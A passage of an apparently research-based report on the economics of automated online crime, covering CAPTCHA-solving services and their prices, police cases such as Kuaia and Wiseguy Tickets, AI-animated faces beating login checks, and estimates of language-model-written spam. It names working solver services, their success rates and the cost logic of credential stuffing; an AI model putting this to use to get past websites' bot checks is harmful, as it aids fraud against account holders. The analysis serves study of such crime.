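Gao and colleagues found that services in China used both machine learning and human workers. According to one service and some earlier studies, machine learning solved most simple text puzzles, and workers handled those that were too difficult for it. The team sent 3,200 text puzzles from 32 websites to five services. For over 93 percent of the 160 combinations of website and service, more than half the answers were correct. One service also solved over 96 percent of tests that involved sliding or clicking on pictures or were based on users' behaviour, but it charged more for these tests.

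Jin and colleagues bought CAPTCHA solutions from five services that were easy to find through Google. Four advertised that people solved every puzzle, and the fifth, CapSolver, advertised that it used only AI. For each of several kinds of CAPTCHA, the researchers sent each service a puzzle every five minutes for a day.

CapSolver was the cheapest of the five on every kind of test. It charged 40 cents per thousand text tests, while the others charged 60 cents to $1.39. It charged 80 cents per thousand for reCAPTCHA v2, which may ask visitors to pick out pictures of an object. It was also the fastest on most tests, and its response times varied least. It solved over 80 percent of most kinds of puzzle, while the services as a group reached 90 percent in most cases. Jin's team were convinced that the advertising was true. None of their evidence came from inside the company, but low prices, high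 speed and steady response times together are hard to explain with human labour.

Ousat and colleagues cite this study for the finding that AI solvers now rival human workers. That is a fair summary for common puzzles, on which CapSolver was cheaper and usually faster, though often somewhat less accurate. It does not apply to FunCaptcha, whose puzzles require logic and spatial imagination. CapSolver listed FunCaptcha answers at $2 per thousand but returned "Unsolvable" every time, as did 2Captcha and DeathByCaptcha, two of the services that claimed to use people.

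The services' claim to use only people was not entirely reliable either. 2Captcha, DeathByCaptcha and BestCaptchaSolver did unexpectedly badly on one type of text puzzle that CapSolver solved over 90 percent of the time. Jin's team suspected that all three were using software that could not read it. AntiCaptcha probably did employ people, since fewer of its workers were online between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when it is night in South-East Asia.

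A worker can also use software without the service's knowledge. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, joined 2Captcha with a throwaway worker account and ran their AI solver, Halligan, on its customers' puzzles. They chose 2Captcha partly because anyone can sign up as a worker. A dishonest worker with a cheap enough solver could do the same for money, and the service might mistakenly describe the answers as human.

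*C-FRAME*, published by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues in 2024, measured demand for human CAPTCHA solving, which was still a substantial business. Many CAPTCHAs now judge a visitor's behaviour in the browser as well as the answer, so customers have to give the solving service the address of the page, which it passes to its workers. The researchers wrote software that posed as workers at two services, and in 92 days it recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. Twitter accounted for 60 percent of the requests, mostly from customers opening bot accounts. Other customers wanted concert tickets, visa appointments or data from US state government websites. Each service decides which requests to send to each worker, so these are only a sample and can't be scaled up to estimate total demand.

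Ousat and colleagues made the most recent purchases, testing seven services on websites they had built. They sent each service 100 puzzles of every type it supported and checked each answer with the CAPTCHA's provider. All seven solved reCAPTCHA v2 every time, but they differed widely in speed and in their results on reCAPTCHA v3, which scores each visitor from 0 to 1 instead of showing a puzzle. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

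| Service | Price per 1,000 answers | Seconds per reCAPTCHA v2 answer | Success on reCAPTCHA v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapMonster | $0.60–1.30 | 8 | 0% |
| CapSolver | $1.00–3.00 | 7–11 | 0% |
| 2Captcha | $1.45–2.99 | 11–14 | 26% |
| ImageTyperz | $1.80–2.10 | 49–64 | 41% |
| Anti-Captcha | $2.00–5.00 | 51–53 | 30% |
| BestCaptchaSolver | $1.80–3.00 | 54–60 | 63% |
| AZCaptcha | $0.10–1.00 | 102–132 | 0% |

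Ousat and colleagues regard answers returned in under ten seconds as a sign of automation. Answers that take 40 seconds or more could come from people or from a program operating a real browser. CapMonster and CapSolver use software by this test. 2Captcha probably does too, at least for reCAPTCHA v2, although it still advertised human work in 2023. The services in Jin's study took 20 to 40 seconds to solve picture puzzles, and 2Captcha now solves them in under 15.

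Speed can be a misleading sign of whether a service uses software or human workers. AZCaptcha was the slowest of the seven on reCAPTCHA v2, yet its lowest price, 10 cents per thousand, is too low for human labour. It may use software for its cheapest puzzles and something slower for reCAPTCHA, or its software may have a long queue.

The slower services still had an advantage on some tests. Only ImageTyperz and 2Captcha offered answers to hCaptcha, another picture test. On hCaptcha's hard setting, ImageTyperz took 83 seconds and was always right, while 2Captcha took 103 seconds and succeeded 58 percent of the time. In 2023 CapSolver sold hCaptcha answers for 60 cents per thousand, and Jin's team considered the test broken. Ousat and colleagues do not say why CapSolver no longer offers them. A change in the puzzles could have defeated its software, as happened to Xrumer, but the company may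 also have had legal or commercial reasons.

### When and why software replaced workers

Recorded prices fell steeply in the first few years and have changed little since. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation, and the studies did not all price the same kinds of puzzle.

| Date | Pay per 1,000 answers | Price to customers per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Up to about $10 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
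| Mid-2008 | $1.50 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Mid-2009 | $1 | – | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2009–2010 | $0.50–1 | $1–20 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2022 | – | From $1.50 | Gao and colleagues |
| 2023 | $0.26 for text, $1 for pictures | $0.40–3.99 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2024 | – | $1–4 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 2026 | – | $0.10–5 | Ousat and colleagues |

The market moved from software to human workers, then back to software. In 2008 a spammer could rely on Xrumer's solvers for common forums, but by 2010 most of the trade had gone to workers. Software took over text puzzles sometime between 2010 and 2022. Jin and colleagues write that programs could break most text CAPTCHAs by 2014, but none of these studies shows how soon the services adopted such programs. The change came later for picture puzzles. At least one large service was selling answers produced by software by 2023,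 and three of the seven services in Ousat's study probably were by 2026. Workers, or programs that imitate a visitor more fully, still do better on hard picture puzzles and on tests that score behaviour.

Software outcompeted human workers on these puzzles even though labour had become cheaper. 2Captcha paid its workers 26 cents per thousand text answers in 2023, about half the lowest wage of 2010. The programs must therefore have improved a great deal or become much cheaper to build and run. Academic researchers and technology companies made rapid progress in computer vision throughout this period, and the services could adapt their methods. The dates fit that explanation, but none of these studies examined a service's code.

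Websites also made solvers more profitable by using the same few tests. In 2010 many large sites designed their own CAPTCHAs. By 2023 popular sites mostly used tests from a few specialist companies, so one solver could work on thousands of sites. Ousat and colleagues found products from four such companies or product lines on 35,786 websites. The shift to shared tests probably mattered less than progress in computer vision, because in 2010 PixProfit's customers were already sending it mostly two kinds of puzzle.

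CAPTCHA companies may also be putting less effort into making puzzles that software can't solve. Jin and colleagues argue that Google and others keep puzzles that programs can already solve because the puzzles are useful for collecting data on visitors' behaviour. A solver for such a puzzle may therefore work much longer than Wilkins's did.

Customers have saved little. Antigate charged $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2010, and most of the services in Ousat's study charge at least that much in 2026. Software sellers charge only slightly less than services that employ people, and some are no cheaper. They may be keeping much of what they save on labor as profit, but they also pay for internet addresses, computing and repairs to their solvers, and no study has measured those costs.

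## Police and court records of automated crime

Police who close a CAPTCHA-solving service can seize its servers and question its owners, so they may learn its total output and identify its other customers. Researchers who buy answers from such a service see only the answers, the price and how long they took.

### The Kuaia case

In February 2017, police in Shaoxing, in China's Zhejiang province, began investigating a complaint from a resident who had lost a little over 1,000 yuan (about $150) by paying a bill for someone posing as a friend online. Investigators followed the trade in stolen passwords behind the fraud and found a CAPTCHA-solving platform called Kuaia, which they closed on 23 March. Wang, Cai and Lu (2017), in *绍兴警方侦破首例利用AI犯罪案* ("Shaoxing police solve the first case of crime using AI"), reported the results from a police press conference that September.

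Kuaia automatically read CAPTCHAs for customers who were testing stolen passwords. Many people use the same password on several websites, so a list stolen from one site will open some accounts on others. Testers use software to try the whole list, and a CAPTCHA on the login page is meant to block the software. Police arrested 193 suspects in 43 groups, which formed a supply chain.

| Part of the trade | Suspects | What they supplied | Main customers |
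|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into websites | 4 | Email addresses and passwords, in lots of 100,000 | Makers and users of password-testing software |
| Writing password-testing software | 9 | Programs that try passwords in bulk | Password testers |
| Kuaia | 2 | CAPTCHA answers | Password testers |
| Testing passwords | 19 | Accounts with working passwords | Fraud gangs |
| Fraud and other online crime | 159, in 28 groups | – | – |

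More than four-fifths of the suspects were at the end of the chain, using the accounts to deceive people. Only two ran Kuaia, the platform that police called the largest of its kind in China. Its builder, a man surnamed Yang, allegedly made over 13 million yuan (about $1.9 million) within a year. The fraudsters did not need to understand machine learning or even know that Kuaia existed.

### Kuaia's output and price

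According to the police, Kuaia performed 25.9 billion recognitions in the three months before it closed, or about 3,300 a second. If each one had taken a worker ten seconds, Kuaia would have needed 33,000 people typing at all times, or 100,000 working eight-hour shifts. Antigate, one of the largest services of 2010, had at least 400 to 500 workers.

Kuaia's profit also suggests that it used software rather than human workers. Even if it earned the whole year's profit in those three months, it made only about 0.5 yuan (7 US cents) per thousand recognitions. If it earned the profit evenly over the year, it made about 0.13 yuan per thousand in those months. Customers may have paid more, because the police reported profit, not sales. But paying workers 50 US cents per thousand, the lowest wage recorded in 2010, would have cost Kuaia about 89 million yuan over the three months, nearly seven times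 its profit for the year.

Cheap CAPTCHA answers are especially valuable to password testers because most of their attempts fail. At the software price of 0.5 yuan per thousand, the CAPTCHAs for 100,000 passwords would cost 50 yuan. At $1 per thousand, a common price for human answers, they would cost about 690 yuan. At a hypothetical success rate of one in a thousand, the tester would get 100 accounts, and the CAPTCHAs would cost half a yuan per account with software or almost seven yuan with people. Some lists would be worth testing only at the lower price, so cheap software can increase crime as well as replace workers.

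This may also explain why Kuaia's reported output is hundreds of times larger than earlier estimates of the market, which were about a million CAPTCHAs a day or fewer. A spammer may need only one correct answer to open an account, but a password tester may need thousands to find one that works. Estimates based on registrations leave out the demand from password testing. They may still be about right on revenue, since Kuaia's reported profit was modest for a service of its size.

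The 25.9 billion figure is hard to verify. Police did not explain how they counted recognitions or how many were correct. They also said they had intercepted more than a billion sets of personal data. If testers had tried every set, Kuaia's total would be about 26 attempts per set, which is possible if they tried each password on many sites and often had to retry a CAPTCHA. But Kuaia may have had customers outside the case, and nobody knows how much of the data the testers had tried. If the true figure were a tenth as large, Kuaia would still have needed more than 3,000 people working around the clock. The profit per thousand recognitions would then be as much as 5 yuan, so the price would no longer be evidence that Kuaia used software.

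### Whether Kuaia's model was new

Police said Yang's platform used deep learning, in which a program with many adjustable parameters learns a task from examples. One officer compared it to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had become famous the year before. Deep learning was by then a standard method for reading images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how advanced Kuaia was.

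Published methods could already do what the police described. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis noted in *I Am Robot*, a 2016 paper about picture CAPTCHAs, that other researchers had recently presented a general attack that worked on any text CAPTCHA. Zhang (2010) wrote a program to read simple text CAPTCHAs, described in *Design and Implementation of a CAPTCHA Cracker*, as coursework for a computer vision class at Zhejiang University seven years before the police closed Kuaia.

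Kuaia was therefore probably an adaptation. Yang seems to have applied a known method to the CAPTCHAs his customers faced and built a service that could handle enormous volumes. The police did not report that Kuaia could read any puzzle that published programs could not, so nothing they described would count as invention. However, their account does not name the software or the network design, so an original improvement in accuracy or speed is still possible. Comparing the seized code with the public systems of 2016 could settle this.

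The purchasing studies show that software took over text puzzles from human workers at some point between 2010 and 2022. The case shows that at least one very large service in China had made the change by early 2017.

A smaller case in Shanghai shows adaptation more directly, although the product was ordinary software, not AI. Ji and Yang (2023) describe a former programmer, surnamed Chen, who wanted to download all the videos of his daughter that he had posted on a video platform. He combined code he found online with his own work and began selling the result for 1,000 yuan in early 2021. He later bought other people's code for getting past platforms' checks. That code could be used to post "likes" in bulk or collect users' personal information. A court sentenced Chen to 18 months in prison and gave two other sellers suspended sentences.

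Chen had learned his skills in legitimate work, as had a former game developer who sold AI software that aimed and fired automatically in shooting games. According to the AI Incident Database's *China Targets AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scandals with New Crackdowns*, the developer made over 6.29 million yuan before a court gave him a suspended sentence in May 2024. Both men took their skills into crime, whereas Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground loses skilled people to technology companies.

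### Wiseguy Tickets

The American company Wiseguy Tickets used automation to buy concert and sports tickets before the public could, then sold them to ticket brokers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), the company bought more than 1.5 million tickets and made more than $25 million. For one Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008, it bought nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

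The indictment alleged that Wiseguy worked with programmers in Bulgaria to build a network of computers that posed as individual customers. The network answered picture and audio CAPTCHAs faster than any person could. The two sides gave different accounts of how it did so, and these lead to different conclusions about AI.

Prosecutors alleged that Wiseguy used optical character recognition, software that reads the letters in an image. Ken Lowson, who ran the company, denied this in VICE's *The Man Who Broke Ticketmaster*. He said Ticketmaster reused a fixed set of about 30,000 CAPTCHA images, so his staff downloaded all they could find, stayed up all night typing the answers, and had the program match each new puzzle to a stored image. The timing, at least, is plausible, since ten people spending ten seconds on each image could finish in a little over eight hours.

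If Lowson is right, the program could not read at all, and only looked up answers his staff had produced by reading the images in advance. Von Ahn and colleagues had warned that a program could beat a CAPTCHA this way, by learning its secrets, without advancing AI. At the 2010 price of about $1 per thousand answers, Wiseguy could have bought all 30,000 for about $30. The answers stayed useful for years because Ticketmaster did not replace the images.

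Both sides had legal reasons to prefer their own version. VICE explains that character recognition helped the government argue that Wiseguy had circumvented Ticketmaster's security, which would be hacking under federal law. The defence wanted to present the program as a very fast customer, and Lowson's lawyer told the E-Commerce Times that it was the computer equivalent of paying friends to camp outside the ticket office. Lowson was also promoting a new consultancy when he spoke to VICE, so he could gain from a good story.

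The indictment partly supports him. Judge Katharine Hayden (2010) summarised it in *United States v. Lowson* as alleging that the defendants built a database of CAPTCHAs and their answers, updated it when they met new ones, and also used character recognition. Both may be true, for example if the company tried character recognition but relied mainly on the database. Hayden refused to dismiss the charges in October 2010, and wrote that a fuller record would show "what exactly the defendants did". Five weeks later, prosecutors offered the chief programmer a plea agreement. Lowson and a partner also pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the question.

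Whichever method Wiseguy used, its motive differed from that of spammers who compare the cost of software with that of cheap labour. Wiseguy made about $17 per ticket, so it could easily have afforded a tenth of a cent for a human answer. But a person needed at least ten seconds to get through Ticketmaster's forms, and by then faster buyers could have taken the best seats. The break-even formula does not distinguish between answers from people and answers from programs, so it misses demand from buyers in a race, who will pay more for software than for workers because it is faster.

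The legal status of this business was unclear at the time. Reselling tickets was often lawful, and the digital rights group EFF objected that the prosecution would let websites use criminal law to enforce their terms of service. The defendants received probation. According to Pollstar's *Wiseguys Get Probation*, Lowson also had to forfeit $1.2 million. Congress did not ban ticket-buying bots until late 2016.

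The prosecution may have spread the idea of using bots. Lowson told VICE that dozens of brokers began making or commissioning them after his case became public. A spokesperson for New York's attorney general said many brokers used ready-made programs that cost a few thousand dollars and worked poorly, while the big brokers wrote their own. This fits the expected pattern of diffusion, in which many people buy a weaker version of a tool that a few experts already have.

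### Animated photographs and face logins

Some apps let users log in with their faces. To check that the camera is facing a live person and not a photograph, they may ask the user to blink, open their mouth or turn their head. Generative AI weakens this test because it can animate a still photograph.

In June 2024, police in Hangzhou, also in Zhejiang, discovered a gang that used this technique to enter accounts on a leading online platform. *Zhejiang Hangzhou releases the interim results of the summer public security crackdown* (2024), an article republished by the AI Incident Database, gives the police account. The gang stole users' photographs and used an overseas AI model to turn them into videos of the required movements. It then copied personal information from the accounts and sold it to fraud gangs. Police arrested four men in August. They had made nearly 200,000 yuan (about $28,000),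 or around 50,000 yuan each.

The gang apparently adapted very little. It used a model somebody else had built and described the videos it wanted in ordinary language, whereas Yang had to train a system for Kuaia. This looks more like diffusion, although the police did not name the model or say how much skill or trial and error the gang needed. The article's reference to "overseas platforms" suggests a hosted model whose provider could have logged the requests, but Hangzhou's internet police found the gang.

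Criminals had used this method to get past at least one official face check 14 months before the 2024 Hangzhou discovery. In April 2023, a Chinese business owner reported that someone had entered her account on a government app and downloaded her company's electronic licence. According to the AI Incident Database, investigators found that the suspect had used her personal information to create an animation of her face. China's Ministry of Public Security has since worked with research institutions on better ways to detect such videos.

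### How the operations came to light

None of these accounts credits an AI company with the discovery. Most of the cases began when a victim complained or the operation did something in public.

| Operation | How it came to light | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
| Wiseguy Tickets | Investigation followed Ticketmaster's lawsuit against another company | About five years before the investigation; just over six in all |
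| Kuaia | A victim of a small fraud complained | Police gave no start date; possibly about a year |
| Chen's programs in Shanghai | Police saw a program on open sale | About a year |
| Face login to a government app | The account's owner complained | Not stated |
| Hangzhou face logins | Internet police discovered them | Not stated; arrests came two months later |

Wiseguy's dates come from the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Joel Stevenson* (2010), which covers the period from late 2002 to January 2009. Ticketmaster knew about Wiseguy before the arrests, since the indictment accused the defendants of ignoring Ticketmaster's demands to stop. But the investigation began only after Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG Technologies, a maker of ticket-buying software. Coding Horror's *Has CAPTCHA Been "Broken?"* quotes a user's claim that RMG's program also read CAPTCHAs automatically.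 Private lawsuits, such as Microsoft's over stolen access to AI models, remain an important source of such cases.

Kuaia was less visible to its final victims. The person who lost 1,000 yuan knew only that a friend's account had sent a false request, and police had to trace the crime back through the fraudsters, the password testers and the data thieves to reach the platform. The websites that received millions of login attempts were better placed to notice, but Wang, Cai and Lu mention no complaint from them. A gang that kept Kuaia's software for its own use would have left police with one fewer link to follow.

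Operations that seek public attention can be much shorter-lived. Ma (2023) reports that a technology company had been making fake videos with the help of ChatGPT since May 2023. On 2 June, police in Shaoxing noticed its video of a local industrial fire that never happened, and on 5 June they arrested three suspects from outside the province. Police records therefore overrepresent crimes that produce complaints or publicity, and probably miss many that produce neither.

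### What police choose to announce

The Kuaia figures come from a press conference, where no defence lawyer could challenge them. Police forces benefit from announcing large totals and first cases. Shaoxing's police presented Kuaia as the first case in China of criminals using AI, and the ChatGPT arrests six years later as the first of their kind in Zhejiang. A force that wants to claim a first has a reason to emphasise the AI in a case even if the criminals relied mostly on stolen data and ordinary software.

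Police researchers may also have an interest in describing the problem as large or the law as inadequate. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), who work for Beijing's police, argue in *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures* that China's laws and technical defences still have gaps, and they call for stronger supervision. They may be right, since face checks failed in both cases above, but two cases are little evidence of how often such checks fail.

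The share of crimes that involve AI can't be calculated from these records. At the Hangzhou press conference, police announced that they had solved more than 4,000 cases of all kinds that summer and broken up 235 gangs, and they described one case involving AI. Those figures don't mean that one crime in 4,000 used AI, because police chose that case as a striking example, may not have recorded the use of AI in others, and had no count of the gangs they did not catch.

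## Spam studied from the receiving end

Spam reaches anyone with an email address or a website, so researchers can collect it in bulk without waiting for an arrest. The text often gives clues to how the sender produced it but rarely shows whether the sender made money. That matters because a spammer's income limits what he can spend on writing.

### What one message is worth

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured a spammer's sales by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that sent spam. Storm's owners sent their commands through intermediate machines, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in some of the spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised shop, where the researchers could count visitors and attempted purchases. The copy's checkout page only returned an error. One campaign, for an online pharmacy, ran through their machines for 26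 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned to the hijacked computers | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

If every buyer had gone on to pay, the 28 shopping baskets would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Someone advertising another firm's pharmacy would keep about half, or $3.93. But the retail price of sending a million spam emails was just under $80, about 20 times as much. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, and that their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's traffic. They estimated that the whole campaign, if it ran all year,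 would bring in $3.5 million before the pharmacy took its share.

Such margins leave almost no money for writing the emails. If the spammer keeps $3.93 per million emails and pays nothing for delivery, a text that a freelancer wrote for $2 would have to go to about 510,000 addresses to earn back its cost. A separate $2 text for every recipient would have cost almost $700 million. Even a language model might be too expensive to use for every email. At a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per message, the text would cost about 25 times what the message earned, so the spammer would have to send each version to at least 25 people or sell something more profitable.

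Kanich and colleagues warn against using their sales rate in any other context, since it comes from one campaign and 28 buyers. People who paid for bulk mailing elsewhere evidently expected much more from each email. *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama and colleagues, found that the median offer for bulk mailing on Freelancer.com was $1 per thousand emails, over 100 times what Storm's pharmacy spam earned per thousand. Perhaps these customers had better address lists or more valuable products, or perhaps they lost money.

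### Templates and spun articles

Storm's owners used templates so that, once somebody had written one, each extra version of an email took practically no work. They sent each hijacked computer a template, a list of addresses and "dictionaries" of subject lines, links and other pieces to insert, and the computer assembled a different message for every address. Spammers had turned to such systems because filters could recognise identical emails.

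Spammers who targeted search engines used similar tricks. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* describes a group of German web servers that built pages by combining grammatical German sentences from a large collection. The researchers looked for similar pages elsewhere, including in a set of 151 million pages from December 2002.

Spammers also use spinning programs to reword whole articles. They post the versions on many websites, with links to the site they want to promote, because search engines tend to rank a page higher if many others link to it. Each copy has to look original because search engines penalise duplicate pages.

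*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) examines The Best Spinner, a program that rewords text by swapping in synonyms and that spammers' forums treated as the standard tool. It cost $77 a year and plugged into Xrumer and other posting programs. Its makers had compiled a dictionary of 750,114 synonyms by hand, with "house", "residence" and "household" as replacements for "home". The dictionary was a real investment by a business that served spammers, but swapping synonyms from a list was hardly an advance in AI.

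Spinning was far cheaper than writing. One seller offered to spin and post 500 articles for $5, or a cent each, while freelancers who reworded articles by hand might earn $2 to $8 an hour. Spun articles didn't have to read well, because the spammer mainly needed to fool a search engine. In one campaign, spammers promoted a site about cameras by posting spun English articles on German and Japanese wikis.

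The dictionary also made spun articles easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues extracted it from The Best Spinner and divided the words of each web page into those the program could replace and those it always left alone. If two pages shared enough of the words it left alone, they were probably versions of the same article. The researchers tested this on 427,881 pages from wikis that spammers had heavily abused and found that 52 percent of the English content pages were spun.

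Of all valid pages on those wikis, 36 percent were spun and another 32 percent were exact duplicates. Nearly half of the spam pages were therefore plain copies, even though rewording them would have cost about a cent each. These wikis were already full of spam, so the share on the web as a whole was presumably much lower. The method also depends on having the spinner's dictionary, and a language model has no fixed list of replacements to extract.

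### Hired writers and account sellers

Search engines could recognise some automatically generated articles, and Motoyama and colleagues argue that this created demand for human writers. Monthly postings for article work on Freelancer.com rose to a peak of nearly 3,000 in August 2010, but prices barely changed. Many buyers wanted existing text reworded well enough to pass a plagiarism checker, and some ruled out simple synonym replacement. Xrumer's developer had similarly turned from software to people when forums improved their CAPTCHAs.

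The researchers hired ten freelancers to write six articles each about skin care, to find out what buyers got for their money. Half of the writers met the requirements for length, keywords and originality in at least five of their six articles. The plagiarism checker rejected only two of the 60 articles. Most of the writers' work scored between *Cosmopolitan*'s and Wikipedia's skin care articles on a standard readability formula. A search engine would have had trouble telling these articles from more expensive writing.

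As a sample of this work, *Dirty Jobs* prints a conclusion that a freelancer reworded from the researchers' draft, with the original in a footnote. The original describes how CAPTCHA-solving had grown into a business of its own. In the freelancer's version, employers hire people to "break encoding" and get around websites' security. The new text is fluent and would have been good enough for a spammer who only wanted links, but it has lost the point about how the trade develops.

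Account sellers combined software with hired labour. The supplier whose email accounts had been opened 2.8 seconds apart charged $20 per hundred on its own website, at least ten times what it paid freelancers for accounts at other email providers. Blacklists already included 81 percent of the internet addresses behind the accounts the researchers bought, which suggests that the supplier used hijacked computers. By 2022, Gao and colleagues had described a trade built around registration bots.

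Motoyama's data end in April 2011, so they don't show when software began to replace the writers. The next large measurements of how spammers produce text came after the release of ChatGPT.

### How much spam language models write

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The researchers examined unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated that in the final month, language models wrote 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

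Nobody can know for certain whether a person or a model wrote a particular email, so the researchers assumed that people wrote every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of those emails that a detector flagged as AI-written was its false-positive rate. The researchers also had models write emails to test whether the detectors would catch them. All three detectors found a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers took their estimates from the most precise one.

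Barracuda's public summary, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), does not give the error rates. Their effect is easy to calculate, however. If a detector catches a share s of AI-written emails and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and it flags a share r of all emails, then the true AI-written share is

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the 51 percent figure for spam is the share the detector flagged. If the detector caught every AI-written email but also flagged 5 percent of human ones, the true share would be 48 percent. If it never flagged a human email but missed a fifth of the AI-written ones, the true share would be 64 percent. These error rates are hypothetical, but they suggest that the finding for spam is fairly robust. The lower figure for business email compromise is more fragile, since the same 5 percent false-positive rate would cut it from 14 percent to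 about 9 percent.

Old emails, which are known to be human-written, show only how often the detector mistakes old writing for AI writing. Since 2022, people may have picked up phrases from language models or used a model to correct their own drafts, and the detector might label either kind of email as AI-written. Researchers can't measure its false-positive rate on recent emails the same way, because they can't assume that people wrote all of them.

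The 51 percent is also a share of emails, not of spammers. Someone who uses a model to produce thousands of versions of one advertisement counts far more than someone who sends a few messages by hand, so a few large operations could account for much of the rise. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, and the share may differ elsewhere. The estimate doesn't distinguish hosted models from open-weight ones, so it can't show how much of this spam appears in provider logs.

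The gap between the two kinds of email makes economic sense. A fraudster hoping for a large bank transfer can spend ten minutes on a message, but a bulk spammer can't. Barracuda makes the related point that business email compromise depends on precision. Detectors may also do worse on these emails, for example if the emails are shorter and contain less text to analyze.

Mimecast, another email security company, gives a much lower number in *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated) because its sample included ordinary correspondence. The company sampled 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025, and its detector classified up to 10 percent of a month's emails as AI-written. Mimecast had trained the detector on 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 that the company had generated with models from five companies.

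Mimecast reports no error rate, and it lists training and test collections of the same sizes. If these were the same emails, the test would not show how well the detector handles unfamiliar ones. Some of the signs Mimecast recommends looking for are also weak, such as "I hope this message finds you well", which plenty of people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) uses data from Reddit to study scams sent to mobile phones, and finds that over 95 percent of them resemble others in meaning but not in sentence structure. Language models could produce this pattern, but so could people rewriting each other's messages. Scams that depend on getting a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became available, but ready-made phishing kits were also spreading at that time. The researchers write that they can't separate human text from AI text or measure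 the influence of language models.

The April 2025 estimate was therefore still the standard one in February 2026, when Barracuda was promoting an *MIT Technology Review* article that relied on it. The share has probably risen since the data ended, because it was already climbing then and better models have become available, but none of these studies measures by how much.

### Why better wording may not bring more sales

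The AI-written emails in Barracuda's data were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but were not significantly more urgent. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, concluded that attackers mostly use AI to improve their writing and have not changed their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). His colleague Asaf Cidon said that AI-generated spam was not a worry as long as it remained text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

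Barracuda also believes that attackers are testing different wordings to see which work best, as marketers do. Its evidence is that many AI-written emails are reworded versions of each other. But Storm's templates and The Best Spinner also produced variants, simply to get past filters. To show that attackers were running tests, researchers would need evidence from outside the emails that the attackers recorded the response to each version and changed their messages accordingly.

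Much spam fails mainly for reasons other than its wording. Mail servers never accepted three-quarters of Storm's pharmacy emails. Many servers consult blacklists of internet addresses that have sent spam, and rewriting an email does not change the address it comes from. Kanich and colleagues found that most email domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's messages after it appeared on a blacklist. Only 28 of 10,522 visits to the shop led to an attempted purchase, even though these visitors had already responded to the email.

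Wording could still greatly affect how much spam gets past filters. When Storm sent the pharmacy emails to the researchers' test accounts at Gmail, only about seven in 100,000 reached the inbox. If rewording the text had raised that to one in 1,000, Gmail users would have seen nearly 15 times as many, even if the new version was no more persuasive. Whether rewording could do this depends on how much weight a filter gives to the text compared with the sender and the links.

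Personal details may matter more than polished writing in getting people to click on phishing emails. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emails that a model tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. Tailoring used to require someone to look up each target and write to them individually, which bulk spammers could not afford.

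### AkiraBot's templates and tailored messages

AkiraBot's operator had a language model tailor each message in a simple way, by mentioning the target's business. SentinelOne also found a 2023 spam comment advertising the same operation, and notes that the operation's earlier campaigns used more consistent wording. The language model therefore improved an existing spam business by replacing one part of it.

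Tailored text was probably a small part of the operator's costs. One of his suppliers of CAPTCHA answers was CapSolver, which Jin and colleagues believed to be fully automated. At CapSolver's 2026 prices of $1 to $3 per thousand, answers for 80,000 messages would cost $80 to $240. Writing the messages would add $8 at the hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent each. Nine customers paying $30 for one month would cover the higher total, not counting proxies and failed attempts. He would need about one customer per 9,000 messages, a far higher response rate than that of Storm's pharmacy campaign, which got one attempted purchase per 12 million emails.

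Nobody outside the operation knows how many customers AkiraBot found. Its logs from January 2025 record over 80,000 sites as successes and about 11,000 as failures, but a success means only that the program submitted its message, which the site's owner may have deleted unread. The larger figure of 420,000 targeted sites comes from combining the logs of several versions and removing duplicates.

SentinelOne discovered the scale of the campaign from these logs. It had found several archives of the spammer's files, though it does not explain where. The archives contained many versions of the program under different names. SentinelOne linked them to one operation because they all used the same proxy password and one of two OpenAI keys. A shop owner who received a single polite message could not have known that hundreds of thousands of other sites were also targets.

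The web addresses in the messages were easier to recognise than the text. SentinelOne published a list of 34 domains, most of them variations on "Akira" and "ServiceWrap", and considers them the easiest thing for websites to block. The operator kept switching domains to avoid being blocked, but he still needed to send customers somewhere they could pay. A filter for those domains would work equally well if the text came from an open-weight model, in which case there would have been no OpenAI key to disable.

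## Studies of criminal forums and AI services for sale

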